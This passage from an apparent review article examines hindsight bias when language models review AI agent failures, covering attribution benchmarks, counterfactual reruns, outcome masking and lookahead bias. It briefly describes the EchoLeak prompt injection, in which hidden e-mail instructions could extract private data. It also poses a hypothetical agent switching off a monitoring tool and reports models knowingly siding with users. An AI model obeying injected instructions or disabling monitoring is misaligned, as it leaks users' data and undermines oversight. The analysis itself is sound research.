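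The comparison can't establish that, because the methods also differ in how much text the model reads at once, what question it has to answer and when it stops. For example, a false alarm at step 3 ends the step-by-step search even if the real mistake comes at step 9. The scoring also counts an answer as correct only if it agrees with people who had read the ending. If they blamed an action that looked wrong only afterwards, a model that judged the action fairly would be marked wrong. And since every run failed, the benchmark can't be used to measure how often a model finds fault with a run that went well.

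A test of hindsight bias would ask the same question about a full log and a truncated copy of it, for example whether the action at step 9 was reasonable given the information the agent had. It would also withhold the correct answer to the task. Supplying the answer raised step-by-step accuracy on the short logs by ten points, which is useful for diagnosis, but it also lets a reviewer see that a search is going in the wrong direction long before the agents could have known.

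### Newer methods and their scores

Deng and colleagues repeated the three methods with newer models and compared them with their own system, DeFA. It maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, follows suspicious steps backward and forward, and then chooses one. These are their results on all 184 logs with the model GLM-5.2:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.5% | 17.9% |
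| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| By halves | 54.9% | 31.5% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |

DeFA scored highest of the eight methods compared, but it still named the wrong step in nearly half of the logs. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) also traces how agents use each other's results, and checks whether an agent introduced an error or passed on one it had received. When it wasn't given the correct answer, it found the right step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than a method that reads the whole log at once. Distinguishing introduced errors from repeated ones also matters for fairness, since an agent that accurately repeats another agent's wrong figure has usually made a smaller mistake than the agent that produced it.

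A larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, does not rely on experts to judge who was to blame. According to *ReCast* (2026), the builders inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. The benchmark has 12,326 such runs, and DeFA found the right step in 80.3% of a sample of 300.

That score is hard to interpret, because inserted errors can be easy to spot from superficial cues. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that reads each step on its own, so it can't check the step against the rest of the run. It still found 95–100% of the faulty steps in two of the benchmark's eight text systems. In one of these systems, the agent's written reasoning stops right after the error. Models trained on that system's labels scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps.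 General models without this training lost at most 9 points. DeFA prompts general models, so it probably depends less on such cues.

Some failures may have no decisive mistake. In *Tau-bench*, a benchmark of tasks for agents that use tools, only 11.1% of failures have a decisive step that a rerun can verify, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026). Where such steps are rare, the step labeled as decisive is almost always the one at which the agent gave up. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this kind of ambiguity with a benchmark that accepts more than one valid explanation of a failure. That is closer to what an incident review should contain, since Palcuie complained that Claude's drafts named one cause when there were usually several.

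### Rerunning the agent

Accident investigators can argue that a crew would have landed safely if it had refused the runway, but they can't test that claim. Developers can test the equivalent claim about an AI agent by restoring the situation before a given step, replacing the action and letting the agent continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that anyone who blames something in an agent's history for its behavior should provide this kind of evidence. They point out that reading a finished log can't separate a cause from something that merely occurred alongside the failure.

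Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a benchmark on this principle. Their agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, answer customers and correct stock records. The procedure has four steps:

1. A reviewing model reads the log of a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step.
2. A program restores the shop to its state before that step and checks that it has reproduced every earlier result exactly.
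3. The program carries out the replacement, and the original agent continues from there five times.
4. For comparison, the program repeats the agent's original action at the same step, and the agent again continues five times.

The score is the success rate with the replacement action minus the success rate with the original. In one run, an agent failed because its e-mail to a customer, at step 43 of 44, was missing or incomplete. Seven reviewing models proposed a different e-mail at that step. The agent succeeded five times out of five with the new e-mail and once out of five with the original, so these models scored 80 points. Another model changed the refund at step 42. The agent failed all five times with the changed refund but succeeded three times out of five with the original, so that model scored −60 points.

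Those three successes also suggest that the bad e-mail was not inevitable. The agent completed the task in most of its new attempts at the e-mail, even though everything up to step 42 was the same. Five attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, but the log of a single failed run contains no information about that rate.

Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 models on 62 failures, with 51.3 points, but none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with other models about which step was to blame but ranked eighth at repairing the runs, so a diagnosis that other models share does not necessarily help repair a run.

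### Measuring how likely the failure was

Unlike the experiments on people and models, reruns can also provide a measured probability to compare with a reviewer's estimate. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file at step 12 and its task fails. The developers restore the moment before step 12 and let the agent choose 100 times. It deletes the wrong file 30 times. They then run the agent 100 times after the wrong deletion, and it fails 80 times. When they run it 100 times after the right deletion, it fails 20 times.

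chance of failure before step 12 = 0.30 × 80% + 0.70 × 20% = 38%

effect of the correction = 80% − 20% = 60 points

If a reviewer who knows the ending says that failure was 70% likely before step 12, the estimate is 32 points too high. Hedden's defense of hindsight does little to justify the higher estimate. It relies on the outcome being evidence of the earlier probability, and one more outcome adds very little to 100 counted runs.

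However, the 38% is the chance of failure in the agent's actual situation, including facts unavailable to it. If a database that the agent had not yet opened was corrupt, all 100 reruns might fail even though nothing in the log pointed to a problem. Likewise, the server with the filling disk might crash every time it was restored to 14:02, but the warning would be no clearer. Reruns therefore test whether a failure was inevitable. They measure how foreseeable it was only if nothing important was hidden from the agent, or if the developers also vary the hidden facts.

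### Randomness, changed environments and model updates

An agent may succeed on a second attempt simply because its output varies. In one set of mathematics tasks in *MASIF* (2026), 42.1% of failed runs succeeded when rerun without any correction, and correcting the supposed mistake brought no clear further benefit. Someone who tested only the correction would have credited it with every success that followed.

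Restoring the exact situation is also harder than it looks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. Copies restored from the same state behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Saving that position removed every difference. The experiment used a fixed script instead of a language model, and the final results did not change, so it is unclear how much such differences would affect a real agent.

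*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports exact replays of 70 out of 94 coding runs on real software. The other 24 printed values that change each time, such as random tokens. Agents that work outside a test system are even harder to rerun. A web page may have changed since the incident, and nobody can take back an e-mail that a customer has read, so developers would need a simulated copy of everything the agent touched.

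The provider may also have updated or withdrawn the model, in which case a rerun tests a different agent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that exact replay may be impossible with models that run on a provider's servers. Developers can still compare success rates over many reruns if the same version is available.

A successful correction does not always identify the original mistake. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that their score rewards an effective intervention, which may come later than the earliest cause. An agent that misread a policy at step 5 could still recover if someone corrected the refund at step 30. A review that reported only that correction would miss the misreading.

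### Reviewers who don't know that the run will fail

Canale and Soulis also had models supervise recorded runs. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the supervisor saw the log so far and could replace one action per run. It did not know how the run would end, and 25 of the 87 runs succeeded. Four models both supervised the 62 failed runs and reviewed their finished logs. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points as a reviewer and 30.6 as a supervisor. For the other three models, the difference was too small to be reliable.

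This comes closer to comparing hindsight with foresight than anything in Who&When, but it measures how much knowing the ending helps with repairs, not whether it distorts judgment. A reviewer of the finished log could also choose any step, while a supervisor could act only before irreversible ones. This difference probably explains little of the gap for GPT-6.1 Sol, since a supervisor could have acted at 90% of the steps it chose in finished logs.

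All five supervisors intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, but in only one to eight of the 25 successful ones. Most of these failures were therefore recognizable before the run ended, so it is reasonable for a review to say that a careful agent could have avoided them. But Canale and Soulis had selected failures that the agents repeated on most attempts, and many incidents do not recur so consistently.

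In *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), failures were much less predictable. The study scored automatic auditors on how well they ranked failing runs above successful ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With partial logs, the best auditor averaged 0.818 on a set of coding tasks but only 0.645 on *tau-bench*. Even with the complete log, auditors that weren't told the result scored at most 0.665 on *tau-bench*. A reviewer who knows that one of these runs failed might see an obvious cause in a log that looks much like those of successful runs. The scores may also be low because the auditors are weak. Zhao and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't show whether the method or the record is at fault.

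### What to keep for an investigation

Few of these checks are possible unless someone has saved the right data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework that links possible causes to the records needed to examine them. The framework borrows from human-factors methods in aviation and similar fields, and divides causes into three kinds.

| Kind of cause | What it covers | Example: EchoLeak |
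|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data, training methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools | The software did not filter out malicious instructions |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information the agent receives | An e-mail contained hidden instructions |
| Cognitive errors | Flaws in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The model may have mistaken the instructions for the user's, or recognized them as malicious and complied anyway |

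EchoLeak was a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could have let attackers extract private data. Ezell and colleagues say public information is not enough to choose between the two explanations in the last row. They leave the question open and list the records that would help answer it, much as Leveson did with the gas outlet at Moerdijk.

They also write that system and contextual factors cause cognitive errors, which should discourage an investigator from stopping at "the agent overlooked it". But the wording of the category still invites hindsight bias. One of their examples is overlooking "crucial information", and investigators often learn from the outcome which information was crucial.

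Ezell and colleagues want developers, and the companies that deploy agents, to keep three sets of records:

- Activity logs with every prompt, every piece of outside information, the model's written reasoning, its actions and the times, for each component of the system.
- System documentation, including the exact model version, a log of changes, and settings such as the random seed. For serious incidents, investigators may also need access to the model itself.
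- Tool information, including versions, permissions, errors, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it.

This is close to what a rerun requires, although Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment suggests saving the position in the random sequence as well as the seed. The agent's written reasoning would also help an investigator establish what the agent was considering at the time, but Ezell and colleagues caution that such reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action.

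Complete logs contain personal data, so Ezell and colleagues suggest putting a redacted version in the incident report and keeping the full one for investigators. They recommend storing everything for an initial period, and longer if an investigation requires it. They cite Anthropic's policy in 2025 of keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after detected violations of its usage rules. But a company that extends storage only for incidents will end up with full records of its failures and none of its ordinary runs, so it could no longer count how often the same action had turned out well.

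### OpenAI's incident reports

Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI disclosed six incidents involving its own models in September 2026 and introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally. OpenAI disclosed four more incidents in October. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company rated two of these "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. A company that kept its logs for only 30 days would have little left to examine or rerun if it found an incident that late.

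With the logs and the same model version, a developer could test an explanation before publishing it. Suppose an agent switches off a monitoring tool during a routine task, and the report attributes this to an ambiguous instruction. The developer could restore the agent to the moment it received the instruction, add that the monitoring must stay on, and compare how often the agent switches it off with and without the change. If the rate hardly changes, the ambiguity was probably not the main cause, and the report should list the cause as unknown rather than give a motive only because it fits the outcome.

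Investigators can also question an agent after an incident, as they would an engineer, but they need to check its answers against the log.

It is unclear whether language models helped write OpenAI's analyses, but others have used them for similar work. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which language models inferred possible causes of AI safety incidents from written reports. Such reports describe incidents whose outcomes are already known, so a model that works only from them cannot compare its findings with a judgment made without knowing the outcome.

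## Telling a model to ignore the outcome and hiding it

When a model knows how an incident ended, a company that wants a fair judgment can add an ignore instruction or use outcome masking, which puts the question to a separate session that never receives the ending. Ignore instructions barely helped Fischhoff's students, a problem masked reviewers avoided because they never learned the outcome. With a language model, experimenters can try both methods on the same case and measure how far the instruction falls short of masking.

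In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) compared telling a model to ignore information with hiding it. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and GPT-4.1, a larger commercial one. The information was a person's race and gender, or which side of a dispute the user was on. They did not test incident outcomes, so their results apply to incident reviews only by analogy.

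### Distance from the blinded answer

The first experiment gives the model one of 65 short cases and a yes-or-no question about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. "Yes" always favors the person. Each case has eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races, plus a blinded version that mentions neither and uses "they". The blinded answer serves as the foresight judgment because the model gives it without information about gender or race.

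Christian and Mazor measured the answers in logits. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit = ln( P(yes) / P(no) )

A probability of 50% is 0 logits, 75% is about 1.1, 90% is 2.2 and 99% is 4.6. Each additional logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The table gives the average distance from the blinded answer, regardless of direction.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
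|---|---|---|
| The full case, with no further instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| The question of what it would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| The full case, then a redacted copy | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every attempt to make the models disregard race and gender moved their answers farther from the blinded ones. The question in the fourth row moved them the farthest, and it is also the closest to what an incident reviewer has to ask. If the blinded answer is 50%, a distance of 1.34 logits corresponds to an answer of 79% (or 21%), and a distance of 5.46 logits to 99.6% (or 0.4%).

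A change measured in logits can look more important than it is. Going from 99% to 99.99% adds 4.6 logits, but the answer is still yes. The models also had to reply in one word without reasoning first, which is not how an agent writes a review.

The instructions partly reduced the average differences between groups, although both models still favored Black people under all three. The instructions could also increase the bias in individual cases. In a case about a scholarship, GPT-4.1 favored men by 0.67 logits, but when asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's gender, it favored women by 1.95. An average hindsight shift could similarly hide large errors in individual incidents. A company might find an average shift near zero across fifty incidents even though half the estimates were much too high and half were much too low.

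### A redacted copy in the same conversation

For the last row of the table, the user shows the model the full case and asks for a version without race and gender. Christian and Mazor supply a correct version as if the model had written it. The user then asks the model to imagine it never saw the original and think only about the redacted text.

This removed any detectable difference between groups, but the answers were still far from the blinded ones, with GPT-4.1 answering yes more often and Qwen less often.

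The likely reason is that the original case was still in the conversation. A language model computes its answer from the whole conversation, and asking it to imagine that it never saw the case adds text without removing any. The unusual request may itself also affect the answer. A control that made the same request about a text with nothing to hide would help separate the two explanations.

An incident agent can easily end up in this position. If it searches the full log and then receives a copy that stops at 14:02, the crash at 14:40 is still in its conversation. A truncated log hides the outcome only if the session contains nothing else about the incident.

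### Calling a fresh copy of the model

Christian and Mazor then let the models start such a session themselves. They provided a tool that sends a text to a new session of the same model. A call works as follows:

1. The first session receives the full case and an instruction to disregard race and gender.
2. It writes a version without them and sends it through the tool.
3. The new session, which has only that text, answers.
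4. The answer returns to the first session, which then gives the final decision.

The models often didn't use the tool. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen called it in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. When asked what they would have decided without knowing either, Qwen called it in 8% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 35%. When told not to discriminate, they almost never called it.

The calls also leaked information about the person's race or gender. GPT-4.1 never named either under the first two of these prompts, but it left gendered pronouns in 33% and 18% of its calls. Qwen left them in 78% and 65%, and sometimes named the race or gender outright. Some calls omitted the question, as if the new session had access to the earlier conversation.

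Christian and Mazor tested what the models would do with a properly blinded answer by redacting the cases themselves and giving the models the new session's reply. Both models nearly always adopted it. Their final answers were closer to the blinded answers than with any other method, and no group had a significant advantage.

The models overrode the blinded answer more often in a second experiment, on 60 disputes between two people, such as roommates who disagree about cleaning. The prompt always contained both accounts in full, and only the labels "my side" and "their side" changed places. Labeling a position "my side" instead of "their side" raised Qwen's support for it by an average of 16.1 logits and GPT-4.1's by 9.3. When told not to be biased in the user's favor, GPT-4.1 favored the other person by 5.9 logits.

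Even when given an answer from a session that didn't know which side was the user's, Qwen reached a different verdict in 15% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 21%. GPT-4.1 followed the blinded answer 83% of the time when it favored the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models sometimes knowingly sided with the user. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a seven-point difference, but the procedure at least records each override.

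Incident reviews closely resemble this experiment, because the person who requests the review is often a party to the dispute. If an engineer on the database team asks whether the database or the network team was at fault, the labels alone could bias the answer.

### What carries over to incident reviews

These effect sizes don't apply to incident reviews. Race and gender should not affect a loan decision, so the answer a model gives without seeing them is the fair one for the whole decision. In an incident review, the outcome is strong evidence about the cause of the failure, so hiding it makes sense only for judging how the situation looked beforehand.

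The reason the instructions failed probably does carry over, because telling a model to ignore the outcome also leaves the outcome in its input. Companies can avoid the problems with the calls by having a program make them instead of the model. The program can cut the log at a timestamp, start the second session every time, and store that session's answer where the first session can't change it.

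Both models tested are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on models from 2026. Jhang did use 2026 models, and telling Claude Sonnet 5.5 to ignore the outcome lowered its estimates by only about four points. That is a much smaller effect than any in the table, though the tasks and scales differ too much for a direct comparison.

An experiment on a different task suggests that models still struggle to keep what they know from shaping what they write. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave five frontier models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and had them write a story. The word never appeared, but a second model choosing between two options could identify it from the story's themes up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When given a stronger instruction to hide the word, some models avoided related themes so much that the second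 model did worse than chance. A model told to ignore the outcome of an incident might similarly write a timeline that dwells on disks without mentioning the crash, or one that leaves out a disk warning that any fair account would include.

However, a fresh session does not necessarily produce a better review. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs and had a model look for them. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6% on a combined measure of errors found and false alarms avoided, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the session that had produced the work. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly worse than the fresh session. A fresh session is useful for judging foresight because the outcome can be withheld from it.

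### Outcomes the model learned in training

Masking the outcome in the prompt cannot remove what the model learned about it in training. Finance researchers call the resulting error lookahead bias, in which a forecast for a past date draws on what happened afterwards. They have studied it closely because it makes models look better at predicting markets than they are.

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to use only what people knew before a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this simulated ignorance in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They gave nine models about 470 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. Some questions were settled before any of the models' training data ended, so the models had probably seen the answers. The others were settled after all the training data ended, so the models did not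 know the answers.

If the instruction worked, the models would do equally well on both sets. Li and colleagues compared Brier scores, which measure the squared difference between the forecast and the result. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two sets. It closed 91% of the gap for questions about business but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get far more coverage.

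Human forecasters scored almost the same on both sets (0.232 and 0.243), which suggests that the later questions were not much harder. Li and colleagues also looked at questions settled in late 2024, after GPT-5.1's training data ended but before DeepSeek-V3.2's did. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two performed about equally well on questions settled after both models' training data ended.

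Reading the model's reasoning does not reliably reveal the problem. When the models reasoned step by step under the instruction, about 98% of their explanations made no reference to later events, yet the gap remained. It was larger for models trained to reason at length (0.097) than for the others (0.067), even though their explanations referred to later events slightly less often. Checking which log lines an incident reviewer cites has the same limitation.

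Better prompts may help somewhat. The 2026 study *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* found that having models recall relevant knowledge before answering made them keep to a pretended knowledge cutoff better than a direct instruction or step-by-step reasoning did. Doing better than other prompts doesn't show that this method works as well as using a model that really doesn't know what happened later.

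### Measuring what a model remembers

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* offers a way to check for such memories before using a model. The model receives only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and has to say whether the share price went up or down that day, or answer "unknown". The measure, called lookahead propensity (LAP), is the probability that the model commits itself:

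LAP = P(up) + P(down)

Since the prompt contains no news, a confident answer has to come from training. For Kodak on July 29, 2020, the day after it announced a large government loan, Llama-3.3-70B gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. The shares had risen by as much as 318% that day. In 7,806 queries about 2024, which is after the model's training data ended, LAP never exceeded 0.01%.

A model can remember an outcome without using it, so the study also tests whether the memory affects forecasts made from news headlines:

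return = β₁ × forecast + β₂ × LAP + β₃ × (LAP × forecast) + error

A positive β₃ means the forecasts predict returns best where the model has memorized the result. β₃ was positive for 2012–2023 and statistically indistinguishable from zero for 2024. The 2024 result is weaker support than it seems, because LAP was practically zero for every company that year, leaving almost no variation to test.

LAP also counts confident guesses. Jia adapted the measure for HindsightBench and checked the models' answers against the actual outcomes. Three small Llama models often gave a definite answer but were right only about half the time, so Jia did not treat their answers as memories.

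The main part of HindsightBench tests what triggers the knowledge. It uses economic data for 258 months, limited to figures published by each month, and presents them in four ways:

- with the date and other identifying context
- with the date only
- with neither
- with a false date, 66 months away from the true one.

Jia counts how often the model predicts that the market will fall, and compares 11 crisis months, such as October 2008, with 36 calm ones. Suppose that with the date, the model predicts a fall in 70% of its forecasts for crisis months and 30% for calm months, and that without the date it does so in 45% and 35%. The effect of the date is then (70 − 30) − (45 − 35) = 30 percentage points.

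This effect ranged from 14 to 33 points in the six models of the 2026 generation. It was also clear in four of the five models from 2025, but in none of the three from 2024 for which Jia could measure it. One of those three, Llama 3.1 70B, remembered many outcomes, but its forecasts didn't change when it saw the date. Memory alone therefore doesn't explain the newer models' response, and Jia does not identify what in their training produced it.

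False dates had a similar effect. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap in pessimism between crisis and calm months was 49.5 points larger when Jia sorted the forecasts by the false date than by the true one. The model responded to what it associated with the date, even when the figures came from another time. If an incident log carries the date and company name of a famous outage, a model could likewise judge it by what it associates with that outage instead of by what the log records.

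Removing the date helps, but a capable model can often infer it. From data without dates, GPT-5.5 identified the correct year for every month before its training data ended, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 95% of those months. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) similarly found that models reconstruct names and dates in economic and financial data from very little context, so neither masking them nor telling the model to respect a historical boundary prevents recall.

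### Famous accidents and private logs

All of this matters for reviews of well-known failures. Removing the names would not disguise them, because few other cases involve a pilot who types R for Rozo or a forgotten function called Power Peg. The same is true of large public outages with published postmortems.

Such cases are also poor tests of hindsight bias. If the model already remembers the outcome, the measured hindsight shift could be too small. The same could be true of the public test items that Jhang used.

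A company could use a version of the recall query as a simple first check. Before supplying any log, it could give the model only the organization and date and ask what went wrong, with "unknown" as an allowed answer. A correct answer rules the case out for a blinded test. "Unknown" is less conclusive, because details in the log might still prompt the model to recall the incident.

If a log is private and dates from after the model's training data ended, the model can't have learned the outcome in training, so truncating the log and using a fresh session does hide it. The published end date is a reasonable guide. Jia found that models' knowledge usually stopped a few months before that date, eight at most, and ran past it in only one of seven cases, by a month. Private logs from before that date are mostly safe too, unless the company published its postmortem or trained the model on its own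 archive.

The model in a blinded session also shouldn't be able to look up later information. FutureSearch, which tests AI forecasters on past events, warns that restricting a Google search to earlier dates doesn't work, because publishers update old articles and the choice of results can hint at the outcome. A company's internal wiki has the same problem if someone edited an old page about the server after the crash.

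### Arguing the opposite case

Arkes and colleagues found that writing down reasons for the other possible answers reduced hindsight bias in the neuropsychologists they tested. The closest tests on language models concern confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts a puzzle from 1960. The model sees three numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, that follow a hidden rule. It guesses the rule, proposes three more numbers, learns whether they fit, and repeats this up to 45 times. A model that suspects "even numbers" and tries only even numbers may never discover that the rule is "increasing numbers". Trying 3, 5 and 7 would expose the mistake.

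Researchers tested two prompts borrowed from studies of people. One told the model to reverse a property of its previous example, and the other told it to look for two complementary rules at once. In six models that reason before answering, the average success rate rose from 42% to 55% with the first prompt and 57% with the second. In five models that don't, it rose from 19% to 25% with the first but fell to 13% with the second. Instructions to consider the opposite can help, but a complicated one may make a weaker model perform worse.

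In this puzzle, though, the model gets new evidence each time it tries something, while a reviewer who only writes a paragraph on why the disk might have stopped filling gets none. An agent with access to the logs could do better by responding to the prompt with a search for earlier warnings that weren't followed by an incident, which would give it new evidence to read before it writes.

*Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering* (2026) tested a prompt that had models state the relevant best practices before answering a dilemma. The prompt reduced other biases but increased hindsight bias when the dilemma included the outcome, apparently because the models used the practices to justify the known answer. In an incident review, a model told that a disk filled up will readily state that teams should monitor disk space, and then write that this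 team should have done so. The study recommends masking the outcome or asking for counterfactual restatements. Rules that the company wrote down before the incident would be a safer standard than practices the model states afterward.

Having the model think longer is not a dependable alternative. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that the version of a model sold for reasoning was never less biased than the other version. Asking for several estimates doesn't reliably help either. In a follow-up experiment, Jhang found that requiring a weight for each estimate increased the average error on probability problems by 2.75 points.

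A conclusion given to a model may still affect its judgment after it checks the evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gives an example in which two AI judges confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived after a move. One judge had received a false expert opinion that the move had failed. That judge scored the work 0.70 and failed it, while the other scored it 0.99.

None of these studies repeats the neuropsychologists' exercise on a model. That would mean telling the model the outcome, asking it to argue for a different one, and comparing its estimate with one from a session that was not given the outcome.

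### Changing the input or only the wording

The corrections differ in whether the session making the judgment still has the outcome.

| Correction | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore instruction | Wording | The outcome stays in the input, and the model may overcorrect |
| Redacted copy in the same conversation | Wording | The original stays in the input |
| Instruction to use only knowledge from before a date | Wording | Half the advantage remained in forecasting |
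| Arguing the opposite case | Wording, unless the model also searches for new evidence | Untested on models that know the outcome |
| Truncated log in a fresh session | Input | The model may know the outcome from training |
| Removing names and dates | Input | The model may infer them from other details |

For a private incident, a company can hide the outcome from the model by running one more session, so it has little reason to rely on the prompt's wording when the model judges what people could have foreseen. Wording still matters in the session that looks for the cause, because the model needs the outcome there and will see it whenever it describes what people did.

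For a famous accident, the only complete solution is a model whose training data ends before the event. Researchers have begun to build such models from dated text. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* mentions one with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards and would probably interpret technical logs poorly. Someone who asks a current model whether the Cali crew should have refused runway 19 has only partial remedies, so the model's estimate of the risk deserves less weight than its estimate for an outage absent from its training data.

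## One outage reviewed with and without the outcome

In an invented outage at an online shop, an engineer starts deploying a new version of the checkout service at 02:00. At 02:10 an alert fires because the service is using more than 80% of its fixed number of database connections. The engineer acknowledges the alert a minute later and continues the deployment. At 02:40 the service runs out of connections and fails. The engineer first suspects the database, then starts a rollback to the old version at 04:25. The shop is working again at 04:40, 120 minutes after the service failed.

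The same alert had fired during 40 deployments in the previous 90 days. Engineers continued the deployment every time, and 120-minute outages followed two of them. The other 38 alerts cleared on their own, because a deployment needs extra connections only while old and new servers run side by side.

### The review from the full log

A model with the full log correctly explains that the failure occurred because the new version did not close its connection after a declined payment. It also writes that the engineer "ignored a clear warning" at 02:10 and that there was no rule requiring rollback after this alert. When asked how likely an outage had looked at 02:10, the model answers 35%.

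The alert's history gives a rate of 2 in 40, or 5%, so the model's estimate of 35% is 30 percentage points too high. Forty alerts are a small sample, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 17%, but 35% is well above that range. Hedden's argument justifies a small increase, to 3 in 41 or about 7%, because the new outage is also evidence about the rate.

Which alerts a reviewer counts could matter more than the sample size. Suppose eight of the 40 alerts lasted longer than ten minutes, and each of the two outages followed one of those eight. By 02:20 the rate would be 25%, and continuing would be harder to defend than it was at 02:10. But a reviewer who knows that this alert lasted half an hour may single out duration only because of that, so the pattern would need to be checked against other months.

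### The same outage with the ending held back

A second review could combine the investigators' methods in five steps.

1. Fix the timeline. A program lists every alert and command since the deployment began, and a model marks which chat messages report an event and which give an opinion.
2. Cut the log at each decision. The copy for 02:10 ends there, but it includes the alert's 90-day history, which the engineer could have looked up. A later copy, for the decision to investigate the database, includes the failure, because the engineer knew about it by then.
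3. Question fresh copies of the model. Twenty new sessions each read the log up to 02:10, estimate the chance of an outage that night and choose what to do next. Twenty more do the same with logs from quiet nights, cut at the same alert. The program stores all the answers.
4. Reveal the outcome. Another session reads the complete log and looks for the mechanism.
5. Rewrite each should-have finding. The new version states what was visible at the time and why the action made sense, or that the reason is unknown.

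Suppose the fresh copies put the chance of an outage at 8% on average, and 18 of the 20 would continue the deployment. The hindsight shift is then 35 − 8 = 27 points. The model overestimates by the remaining 3 points of the 30-point excess even without the ending. If the copies that read logs from quiet nights average 7%, the alert on the night of the outage looked much like the alerts on quiet nights.

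Parts of this procedure have been used elsewhere. In *Investigating Workplace Investigators*, MacLean and Schael tested something like the first step on professional investigators and students. Participants separated facts from opinions in a witness statement either before or after judging the likely causes. Those who separated them before judging the causes misclassified fewer opinions.

For the second step, *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (2026) measures the share of a system's selected items that date from after the cutoff, and accepts a test only if that share is zero. An average close to zero isn't enough, since a single message about the crash would reveal the outcome.

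The order of the questions in the third step also matters. In the drawbridge experiment in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995), participants who favored the precaution gave similar average probabilities whether or not they knew about the flood (17.8% and 15.9%), and so did those who opposed it (6.5% and 7.0%). Participants may therefore have decided first and then chosen a number on the matching side of the 10% threshold. A reviewing model should give its estimate before the prompt mentions a threshold or a rollback.

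Medical researchers have a precaution that would fit between the third and fourth steps. *Blinded interpretation of study results can feasibly and effectively diminish interpretation bias* (2014) describes investigators who see the results of a trial without knowing which group received the treatment. They write one interpretation for each possibility, sign the document and only then learn which is correct. A fresh copy could judge the 02:10 decision twice, once assuming that an outage followed and once assuming that the alert cleared. Unlike the two interpretations of a drug trial, these two judgments should be the same, so any difference is a sign of outcome bias.

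### The rewritten findings

The finding about the mechanism stays as it was. The finding about the engineer becomes:

> The connection alert fired at 02:10. The engineer acknowledged it at 02:11 and continued, as engineers had after all 40 earlier alerts. Outages followed two of those 40 alerts. The alert looks the same whether connections are rising temporarily or leaking. The log does not show whether the engineer opened the connection graph.

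The last sentence gives a person something to ask the engineer. The finding about the missing rule becomes:

> No written rule covered this alert. Two outages had followed it in 90 days, and there is no record that anyone reviewed the alert after either one.

This still criticizes the company, but the criticism rests on two outages that had already happened. It also doesn't assume that rollback was the right response.

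The wording of the prompt could help at this stage. Nakayashiki added three sentences telling models to judge a decision only on what was known beforehand. The share of runs in which models chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instruction after successes and failures, and letting models say that nothing needed to change, reduced the share to 3.1%. Neither change worked for every model. Nakayashiki also tested them only on chance failures, so a model allowed to recommend no change might miss a tool that had really broken.

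### Whether the rollback rule pays

Suppose a rollback makes the shop slow for 15 minutes. Over the previous 90 days, the rule would have had this effect:

cost = 40 rollbacks × 15 minutes = 600 slow minutes

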